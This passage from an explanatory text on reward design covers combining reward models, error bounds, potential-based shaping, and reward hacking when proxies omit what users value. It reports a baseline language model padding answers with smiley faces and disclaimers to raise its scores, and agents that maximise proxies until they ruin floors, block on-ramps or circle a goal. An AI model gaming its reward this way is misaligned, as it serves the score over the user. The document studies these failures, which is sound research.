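Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 on both. Each answer's scores add up to 2. The transformation changes the harmlessness scores to −4 and 0.69, so the totals become 4 − 4 = 0 and 1 + 0.69 = 1.69, and training favours the second, safer answer.

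The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and the same base model for both reward models. The data came from Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people marked one of two answers as more helpful or more harmless. The baseline model was trained on the plain sum of the reward models' scores. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared answers from the two trained models on test sets of about 2,000 conversations each.

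In the harmlessness comparisons, 55% were ties. The larger model chose the transformed version in 75% of the rest, so out of 100 comparisons, the transformed version won about 34 and lost about 11. On helpfulness, it won only 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

To find out which part of the transformation mattered, Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed one part at a time.

| Transformation | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
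|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Logarithm above 0 only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Doubling below 0 only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the doubled penalty. With ties counted as half a win, the version without the logarithm had win rates of 57% on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness, compared with 61% and 52% for the full transformation. With the logarithm alone, the model often dodged the question, which is surprising because the logarithm makes extra harmlessness less valuable and should give the model less reason to dodge. According to the paper, the results are somewhat sensitive to the settings.

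The baseline model, trained on the plain sum of the two scores, padded its answers with smiley faces, "I hope this helps!" and statements that it was not a doctor, which apparently raised its scores. In the examples the paper prints, the transformed version's answers to the same questions read better. But a language model judged the results instead of people, and the trained models were tiny by current standards. The baseline also gave the two scores equal weight, so the main comparison doesn't show whether giving harmlessness more weight would have worked as well as transforming the scores.

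Whether this kind of change improves alignment depends on what the scores mean. If they were already the user's utilities for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the user's total utility were their sum, transforming one of them nonlinearly would make the reward less aligned. But reward models trained separately have no common scale, and a user might well mind severe harm more than a sum of the scores implies. In that case, the transformation could bring the reward closer to the user's utility.

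Applying a nonlinear function to a score that is already an average can't recover the information lost in averaging. The cleaning robot's penalty of 6 for a hard scrub represents a one-in-five chance of losing 30, but a certain loss of 6 would get the same penalty. A designer who thinks the user minds severe damage more than the reward implies should change the 30 and recompute the average instead of transforming the 6.

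### How much a small error can cost

Few rewards will match the user's expected utility exactly, so the designer needs to know how much utility the user can lose from an error. As shown earlier, if each action's expected reward is off by at most ε, the user loses at most 2ε in expected utility on a single decision. These losses can add up over many steps.

Suppose that after every history, the reward for each action is within ε of the user's expected utility for that step. The error in a policy's expected total is then at most

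ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Call the user's best policy *p* and the agent's policy *q*. Write *U* for a policy's expected total utility and *G* for its expected total reward. The user's loss is

*U*(*p*) − *U*(*q*) = [*U*(*p*) − *G*(*p*)] + [*G*(*p*) − *G*(*q*)] + [*G*(*q*) − *U*(*q*)]

The first and last brackets are each at most ε / (1 − γ). The middle one is at most zero, because the agent chose *q* to get the highest expected reward. The user therefore loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ).

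With a reward error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the user's loss is at most 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 20 because future steps count for more. The loss can reach the limit. Suppose one action is worth 6.0 to the user at every step, another is worth 5.8, and the reward gives 5.9 to both. The agent may choose the worse action every time, which loses 0.2 per step, or 2 in total with a discount factor of 0.9.

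An agent that doesn't find its best policy adds to the loss. If its expected total reward is δ (delta) below the highest possible, the middle bracket is at most δ, and the user loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) + δ. The division by 1 − γ also appears in Hauskrecht's analysis of a common planning method, which improves its estimates of each state's value in repeated rounds. Hauskrecht shows that if the discount factor is 0.9 and no estimate changes by more than 0.1 in the latest round, every estimate is within 0.9 of the correct value.

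The limit on the user's loss depends on the largest error, not the average one. The reward that did not account for the rough pad was exactly right for gentle and hard scrubbing, but it assigned 9 to scrubbing with the rough pad, which is worth −3. If the rough pad was used in one in a thousand of the scrubs in the designer's records, the average error would be only 0.012. But the error makes the robot choose the rough pad every time, so the user loses 9 per floor.

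A large error can also be harmless. Doubling the cleaning robot's rewards introduces errors of up to 10, but the robot still scrubs gently and the user loses nothing. Before using the bound, the designer should undo any safe changes, such as scaling, that make the reward look further from the user's utility than it is. Some measures of the distance between two rewards do this automatically.

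## Adding guidance with potential-based shaping

An aligned reward ranks the robot's policies correctly, but the robot may take a very long time to find the best one. Suppose it receives no reward until it reaches a spill, and only one sequence of ten moves gets it there. If it starts by choosing among four directions at random, it will find that sequence about once in a million attempts. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

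These extra rewards can easily backfire. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It gained reward on every lap because it lost none while riding away from the goal.

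### A doorway on the way to a spill

Suppose the cleaning robot is standing in a doorway. It can go to the spill and wipe it up, which is worth 10 and ends the task, or stay put, which is worth nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer wants to reward the robot for getting as far as the doorway.

If the designer pays 5 for every step that ends in the doorway, staying there forever earns 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50, so the robot never goes to the spill. Instead, the designer can give the doorway a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. Writing Φ (phi) for the potential, the extra reward for each step is then

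*F* = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Going to the spill now earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. Staying earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step, which adds up to −5 if the robot stays forever.

| Extra reward | Go to the spill | Stay forever | Advantage of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 for each step that ends in the doorway | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Potential of 5 for the doorway | 5 | −5 | 10 |

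The robot gets the encouragement when it arrives in the doorway. Stepping there from its charging dock earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going on to the spill earns another 5 one step later. The whole trip from the dock is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as without shaping.

### Why the terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, write Φ₀ for the potential of the state where the agent starts, Φ₁ for the next state, and so on. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

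(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ₁ and the second contributes −γΦ₁, so these cancel. Every later potential cancels in the same way, and after *n* steps all that remains is

γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. After 50 steps, a potential of 5 contributes only 0.03. If the task does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ₀, which the agent can't affect because it depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

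This cancellation doesn't involve any probabilities, so a shaped reward, unlike one changed by S′-redistribution, remains safe when the brush wears down or the robot moves to another house.

The one-off reward of 18 in the previous section, which corrected for a bonus of 2 per step, works for the same reason. If the end of the task has a potential of 0 and every other state has a potential of −20, the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 for each ordinary step. For the last step it is 20, which is the usual 2 plus the extra 18.

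The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit this result to an earlier paper, published by Porteus in 1975, and credit Ng and colleagues with a partial converse.

### The converse

Conversely, no other kind of extra reward is safe in every environment. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this result precisely. If no potential can produce a shaping reward *F*, then there are transition probabilities and an original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it.

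The words "there exist" mean that a bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in some environments. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for each step that ends in the doorway isn't potential-based, but the robot would earn only 5 by staying there forever, so it still goes to the spill for 10. If the spill were worth 4, the same bonus would keep the robot in the doorway. A designer who wants to use such a bonus has to know the environment well enough to check that it does no harm.

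The original proof allowed for any transition probabilities, but a designer usually knows something about them, for example that the robot can't pass through walls. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that even if the designer knows which steps are possible, potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, provided the environment meets one condition. Wherever a state can lead to two different next states, one action must be able to lead to the first and a different action to the second.

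### Why shaping cannot supply a missing attribute

Since shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it can't correct a reward that omits something the user values. If the original reward ranks hard scrubbing above gentle scrubbing, every shaped version does too, because later shaping rewards cancel any penalty the designer builds into the potential.

The tenant from the previous section loses a deposit worth 30 if the flat has any scratches at the end of the tenancy. Suppose the flat has three rooms. After *k* hard scrubs, the expected loss is 30 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ). The designer sets the potential to minus this amount, using the robot's count of its own hard scrubs, and doesn't discount future rewards.

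The robot then receives shaping rewards of −6, −4.8 and −3.84 for three hard scrubs. When the tenancy ends, the potential returns to zero and the robot receives +14.64, which cancels those penalties.

| Original reward | Shaping | Scrub every room hard | Scrub every room gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning only | No | 27 | 18 |
| Cleaning only | Yes | 27 | 18 |
| Cleaning, minus the expected loss of deposit at the end | No | 12.36 | 18 |
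| Cleaning, minus the expected loss of deposit at the end | Yes | 12.36 | 18 |

If the reward counts only cleaning, the robot scrubs hard with or without shaping. The shaping penalties might discourage hard scrubbing early in training, but a robot that learns well will discover that later shaping rewards cancel them. To stop the scratches, the designer has to penalize them in the reward itself, as the aligned reward does.

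Shaping is useful in the last row, where the refund at the end of the tenancy cancels the charge for the deposit. In effect, the robot is charged for each hard scrub as soon as it makes one. The total charge is the same, but the robot learns of it months earlier. Shaping can therefore give an agent an earlier signal about utility that the user gains or loses later, as long as the original reward already includes that utility.

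### How a good potential speeds up learning

The ideal potential for a state is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from there, usually written *V**. As Klassen explains, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the state's potential. If the potential is *V**, the best action in each state is worth 0 and every other action is worth less.

In the spill example, *V** is 10 in the doorway and 9 at the dock. If these values are the potentials, moving from the dock to the doorway earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and wiping up the spill earns 10 − 10 = 0. Staying in the doorway earns −1 and staying at the dock earns −0.9, so the robot can find the best action by looking only one step ahead.

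A designer who knew *V** would already have solved most of the problem, but a rough estimate of it can also help. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each move earns −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent gets 0.8 squares closer per move, so it needs about ten moves from eight squares away, and they set the potential there to −10. A step closer then earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a step away earns −1.25 − 1 = −2.25. Without shaping, both earn −1, and the agent can't tell which is better until it has reached the goal.

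They also tried a grid where the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, with a potential based on how many it has collected. Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora on how the potential affects Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total reward each action in each state will lead to. Shaping with a potential has the same effect as leaving the reward unchanged and starting each estimate at the state's potential instead of at zero. The two methods' estimates for a state always differ by that potential, so a learner that chooses actions by comparing the estimates within a state will choose the same actions with either method.

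A potential therefore acts like a first guess about which places are valuable, and experience then corrects that guess. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this equivalence holds for every learning algorithm, particularly those that store their estimates in a neural network instead of a table.

### Potentials that use what the robot cannot see

Designers can often see more during training than the agent can see in use. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives simulators and more precise sensors as examples. The agent may use the hidden state during training, but its final policy must depend only on its own history.

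A designer can safely base a potential on the hidden state. The shaping terms cancel along every possible course of events, whether or not the robot can observe it, and leave −Φ₀. Because the starting state now includes hidden facts, Φ₀ may vary from one run to the next. But the robot's policy can't influence how a run starts, so the average of Φ₀ is the same for every policy, and shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount.

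For example, suppose there are two doorways, each one step from the dock. The spill is behind the left one with probability 0.7 and behind the right one otherwise, and the robot has time to enter only one room. The simulator contains the spill's location, but the robot can't observe it until it enters the room. The designer gives a potential of 5 to whichever doorway leads to the spill. Going left is then worth 0.7 × (4.5 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.3 on average, and going right is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Shaping changes neither value, but it lets the robot find out one step sooner whether it chose the correct doorway.

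The learning algorithm can use these rewards to adjust the policy, but the policy must not take them as an input. Otherwise the robot could learn to try the left doorway first and cross to the right one whenever the reward is zero. This would work well in the simulator, where a zero means the spill is on the right. In a real house there is no shaping reward, so the robot would always read zero and cross to the right. It would then earn 0.3 × 8.1 = 2.43 on average instead of 6.3.

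A designer with a scratch detector in the workshop should subtract 30 from the training reward itself for each scratch. Using the detector in a potential would fail for the same reason as with the deposit, since the robot would get the penalty back.

Potentials can also depend on the past. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same cancellation to potentials that depend on every state the agent has visited. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the agent's whole learning process as one long decision problem and proves a version of the theorem and its converse for that problem. An extra reward is then guaranteed to preserve the best way of learning only if it is a difference of potentials that depend on the agent's full history.

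### When the terms don't cancel

**If the final state has a nonzero potential**, the term γⁿΦₙ remains, and it depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. With shaping, the first earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

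Grześ earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last step. This doesn't work, because the same difference in potential can arise one step earlier. The solution is to set the potential to zero in any state where a training run stops, even if the task isn't finished. Suppose the doorway had a potential of 20 and each run lasted two steps. A robot that went to the doorway and stayed there would keep a shaping reward of 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, which is more than the 9 it could get by reaching the spill. If the designer counts the doorway's potential as zero when the run stops there, the robot keeps no shaping reward. The doorway can still have its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

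**The shaping uses the wrong discount factor.** A designer might forget to multiply the new potential by γ before subtracting the old one. The robot then gets no penalty for staying in the doorway but still gets a penalty of 5 for leaving it. It would still go to a spill worth 10, but it would ignore one worth 4, because 4 − 5 is less than 0.

**The potential changes during training.** Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko showing that changing the potential is safe if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Suppose the designer raises the doorway's potential from 5 to 8 while the robot stays there for one step. That step earns 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, and going to the spill afterwards earns 10 − 8 = 2. The total is 2.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 4, compared with 9 without shaping, so the difference is still the starting potential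 of 5.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies the same even if the potential is wrong. Designers can therefore improve a potential as they go, and the paper does this with the help of a model that can interpret images.

**The potential depends on the action.** A designer may want to recommend an action rather than a place. The designer then assigns a potential to each action in each state, and shaping lowers the action's value by that potential. In the doorway, going to the spill at once is worth 10, and waiting one step before going is worth 9. If the designer recommends going by giving it a potential of 5 and waiting a potential of 0, the shaped values are 5 and 9, so the robot waits. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has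 to add the potential back when it chooses an action, which restores the values of 10 and 9.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy after all. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) adds that only the first action in each run is sure to remain optimal. The researchers who found the flaw proposed gradually reducing the extra reward to zero, so that the agent finishes training on the original reward.

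### Rewarding value instead of an increase in value

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to a more valuable state. A reward that pays the agent for being in a valuable state can look similar, but it behaves very differently. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* studies rewards of the form

(1 − β)*r* + β*V**

where *r* is the true reward, *V** is the value of what comes later, and β here is the share of later value in the mixture. One might expect such a reward to guide the agent like shaping does, since it pays the agent for being where people would want it to be. The paper shows that even a small β can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

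Its example has three states, which could describe a robot that waits for a room to become free, fills its bucket and then cleans the room. Waiting has a reward of 0, filling the bucket has a reward of -1, and cleaning has a large positive reward, after which the robot must wait again. At the tap, the robot can either go and clean or keep filling the bucket. The user wants the highest average reward per step, without discounting.

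Suppose cleaning earns 100 and the average wait is 98 steps. A robot that always moves on from the tap earns 99 in every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step, while one that stays there gets −1 per step. But being at the tap is worth about 97 more than waiting, because cleaning comes next. If the reward is 97% true reward and 3% later value, each step at the tap earns −0.97 + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94. Moving on earns only 1.02 per step, so the robot stays at the tap forever.

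The same values would be harmless if used as potentials. A robot that stays at the tap doesn't increase its potential, so it would get no extra reward to offset the penalty of 1 per step.

Reward learning can produce this mixture by accident, because people judge a short clip of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen after it. The paper proves that if each clip shows a single step and unlimited comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is *V** plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of *r* and *V**.

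The proof that this leads to the worst possible behaviour covers only the three-state example. According to the paper, similar problems should arise wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in a low-utility state that leads to them. A robot that could clean another room straight away would have much less reason to stay at the tap.

### Potentials learned from somebody else's records

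The theorem covers each policy's return, but not how long an agent takes to find a good policy. Because training time is limited, a misleading potential can leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have found without shaping.

One way to estimate a potential is from records of someone else doing the task. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, study what happens when that person could see something the agent can't. In the earlier case where one floor in five is soft wood, suppose a human cleaner scrubs hard only on tile. In the cleaner's records, hard scrubbing never causes a scratch and is worth 9, but for a robot that can't tell the floors apart it is worth only 3. Floor type is an unobserved confounder, a hidden fact that influences both the cleaner's choice and the result. More of these records wouldn't correct the error.

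Li and colleagues describe a robot walking along a hallway. It can take small or big steps, and when it is unstable, it needs a particular step size to regain its balance. The robot can't sense which size it needs, but the two walkers in the records could. One always took the right step, and the other always took the wrong one.

| Source of the values | Value when unstable | Value when stable | Gain from becoming stable |
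|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's true best values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Records of the competent walker | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Records of the incompetent walker | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

A potential based on the competent walker wouldn't encourage the robot to regain its balance, and one based on the incompetent walker would penalise it for doing so.

The method calculates an upper limit on how well the agent could do. For each action, it weights the average recorded result by how often the person chose that action, and assumes the best possible result the rest of the time. In the cleaner's records, 80% of scrubs are hard, with an average value of 9, and 20% are gentle, with an average value of 6. The best possible result is 10, so the limit for hard scrubbing is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2. The limit for gentle scrubbing is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10, which is also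 9.2. The robot can really get 6, so the limit is correct but loose. For tasks with many steps, the method works backwards from the last step. If there are several sets of records, it uses the lowest limit for each state.

A potential that is too high does less damage than one that is too low, because an agent will visit a place it overrates and discover the mistake, but may never visit a place it underrates. Li and colleagues prove a tighter upper bound on their learning algorithm's total regret (the utility lost during training by choosing worse actions) when the potential is never below the true best value and not too far above it. For the actions that the potential helps to rule out, the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of steps in a run instead of the sixth.

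Their potentials change from step to step, so the terms cancel only if each step uses the next step's potential for the state the agent enters. Their formal statement uses the same step's potential for both states, so its terms wouldn't cancel, but the algorithm they tested correctly uses the next step's potential for the state the agent enters.

They tested the method in four small grid worlds where wind could blow the agent off course. The agent couldn't sense the wind, but some of the demonstrators could. In two of the worlds, an adventurous demonstrator took a risky route past lava only when the air was still, but the records didn't include this condition. Potentials based directly on the records slowed learning because they kept drawing the agent towards a route where the wind blew it into the lava. With the upper limits as potentials, the agent learned the safe route efficiently. In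 an empty world without lava, all the potentials worked about equally well.

The method also beat learning without shaping, but that comparison is less informative. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the unshaped algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, while these worlds penalized the agent 0.1 per step and 1 for touching lava.

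## When no feature covers something the user values

An agent's full record of actions and observations always satisfies structural alignment, so a designer can in principle cover any attribute, but they have to know that the attribute matters and how the agent's actions affect it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that gaps in rewards are as routine as gaps in contracts and have similar causes. The designer may not think of every circumstance, may find one too expensive to cover, may not know how to build a reward for it, or may plan to deal with it later.

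Suppose the cleaning robot's user also values the varnish on a wooden floor, and each pass of the brush removes a little. Nobody tells the designer this. The robot could easily count its passes, but its reward depends only on the dirt reading.

### Trading varnish for cleanliness

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an agent whose reward omits some of what the user values. The user's utility rises with each of *L* attributes, but the agent's reward covers only *J* of them and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, so once the agent has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world to increase its reward until the reward can go no higher.

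For the varnished floor, *L* is 2 and *J* is 1. Write *c* for cleanliness and *w* for varnish, in units chosen so that each pass adds 1 to *c* and takes 1 from *w*. The floor starts with *c* = 0 and *w* = 6, and *c* + *w* can never exceed 6. Let the user's utility, on a new scale where a perfect floor is worth 0, be

*U* = −64/2ᶜ − 64/2ʷ

The reward is only the first term, −64/2ᶜ. Each pass halves the loss from dirt and doubles the loss from wear.

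| Passes | Varnish left | Reward | Loss from wear | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −64 | 1 | −65 |
| 1 | 5 | −32 | 2 | −34 |
| 2 | 4 | −16 | 4 | −20 |
| 3 | 3 | −8 | 8 | −16 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 16 | −20 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | 32 | −34 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 64 | −65 |
| 7 | −1 | −0.5 | 128 | −128.5 |

The first three passes raise the user's utility by 49. The robot continues because a fourth pass raises its reward by another 4. After six passes the user's utility is back to its starting value, and from the seventh the brush wears into the wood itself. After ten passes the user's utility is about −1,024, while the reward is within 0.1 of its upper limit.

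### Why the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed reward that omits an attribute eventually pushes the user's utility below any level you choose, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
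- An omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

The argument has four steps. Take −20 as the level.

1. Among the achievable states with a utility of at least −20, one has the highest reward, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set. Here it is the floor after four passes.
2. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. This increases its reward.
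3. The new state must have a utility below −20, because the state in step 1 already had the highest reward of all the states at or above that level.
4. An agent that drives its reward towards the upper limit eventually exceeds the reward in step 1. From then on, the user's utility stays below −20.

The same steps work for −1,000 or any other level, and it makes no difference how clever the agent's method of optimisation is.

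The theorem covers where the agent ends up. Whether the agent does some good first depends on what the paper calls sensitivity, meaning how much the user gains when a little more of the shared resource goes to a given attribute. On the unscrubbed floor, the user is 64 times as sensitive to cleanliness as to varnish, so trading varnish for cleanliness helps. After three passes the two sensitivities are equal, and further trading does harm. The theorem's first condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums with one term per attribute, and the amount of resource needed to increase an attribute never approaches zero.

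### When an incomplete reward does no harm

The result depends on each of these assumptions. If the user's utility were 2*c* + *w*, with no diminishing returns, every pass would raise it by 1, however many the robot made. If a hard sealant stopped the brush at *w* = 2, the robot would finish after four passes with the user's utility at −20 instead of −65. If the brush didn't wear the varnish at all, the omission would do no harm. If somebody had already scrubbed the floor three times, even the robot's first pass would lower the user's utility.

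Utility can fall without limit under the paper's theorem, but not in its own example. A recommender system's designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, total utility is 16. It could reach 20 with 5 of each, but the reward is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1. The loss is limited because squaring restricts large negative values as well as large positive ones, whereas the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

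Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without a resource limit, for fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes. They contrast an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent one, which rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They prove that when the second outcome is far worse than the first, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer provides an impractically large amount of information about what the designer values. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, just as the cleaning robot would do very well if its battery died after three passes.

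Language models often show the same rise and fall. Researchers can't measure a user's utility directly, so they choose one reward to represent it, the "gold" reward, and train the model on an imperfect substitute, called a proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates a pattern that Gao and colleagues found in 2023. As training moves a model away from its starting behaviour, the gold reward at first grows with the square root of the distance, then peaks and falls. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

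*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. It can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that training selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the highest-reward outputs do the most damage. With such errors, a model can seem fine while it stays near its starting behaviour and then get much worse as it moves further away. In the paper's calculations, a proxy that correctly ranked about the top 40% of responses was nearly as good as a perfect one.

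### Holding the unrewarded attributes still

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything its reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, and the reward equals the user's utility at those values, then every gain in reward is an equal gain in utility.

This remedy can forbid useful work. A cleaning robot that must leave the varnish alone can't scrub the floor, so the user forgoes the gain of 49. The remedy also requires the agent to recognise changes in attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to avoid this requirement by penalising any large change to the world, but such a penalty treats good and bad changes alike. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that carries boxes across a room with a vase in its path. The robot should normally go around the vase, but if the boxes hold medical equipment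 that injured people urgently need and there isn't time to go around, it should knock the vase over.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A designer can also limit how far the agent departs from behaviour already known to be tolerable, such as typical human driving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call this behaviour the base policy in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

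Even a very high correlation doesn't prevent this. Suppose the user's old robot made 0, 1, 2 or 3 passes equally often. Over those floors, the correlation between the dirt reward and the user's utility is 0.997. But the old robot never made a fourth pass, so the correlation provides no evidence about what a fourth pass does, and a new robot that maximises the dirt reward will ruin the floor.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. If *r* is the correlation and *g* is the gain in the proxy, the gain in the true reward is at least

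(1/*r*) × [*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)]

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², grows quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did, and the guarantee doesn't cover things the base policy never did. For a robot that always makes three passes, *g* is 1.03 and χ² is 3. The formula then guarantees the user a gain of at least 17.3 over the old robot's average. The real gain is 17.75.

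This suggests training the agent on the proxy minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

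They tested this in five settings, and in several the proxy left out something important. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed, so the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway moving. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
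|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every setting, and adding the chi-squared penalty did better. But staying close to familiar behaviour can give up most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic setting, the penalised policy achieved about 11% of the gain from training on the true reward, compared with 86% in the glucose setting. The results also somewhat overstate how well each method would do in practice, because they use its best penalty strength, which a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know.

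Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is tighter, rising from 17.3 to 17.7 for the robot that always makes three passes. Across five test environments, their policies consistently had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. The designer still has to assume a value for the correlation, and the method can't protect against surprises in situations the base policy never reached.

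### Letting the user revise the reward

A user who inspects the floor after every pass can switch the robot off after the third, when their utility is −16. If they inspect it only after every fifth pass, their utility is −34 by the time they look, and if they inspect it only after every tenth, it is about −1,024. This remedy therefore takes the user's time, and it works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the user to react.

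Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that even revising the reward frequently isn't safe with a wasteful agent. In the worst case, the agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, so the user's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to. If the user keeps updating the reward to cover the attributes they are currently most sensitive to, each small step makes them better off.

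Revising the reward may not reach the best outcome on its own. To guarantee it, the user has to combine revision with the previous remedy, rewarding only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step while the agent keeps all the others fixed. The user also has to know their own sensitivity to each attribute, and the agent must not interfere with the revisions.

Revising the reward model has had mixed results for language models. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a proxy reward model to match an expert model's judgements. The updates restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but when the researchers trained the proxy only on the expert's numerical scores, the language model over-optimised each new version within 200 training steps. Over-optimisation was less of a problem when the proxy also learned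 from the expert's written feedback. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

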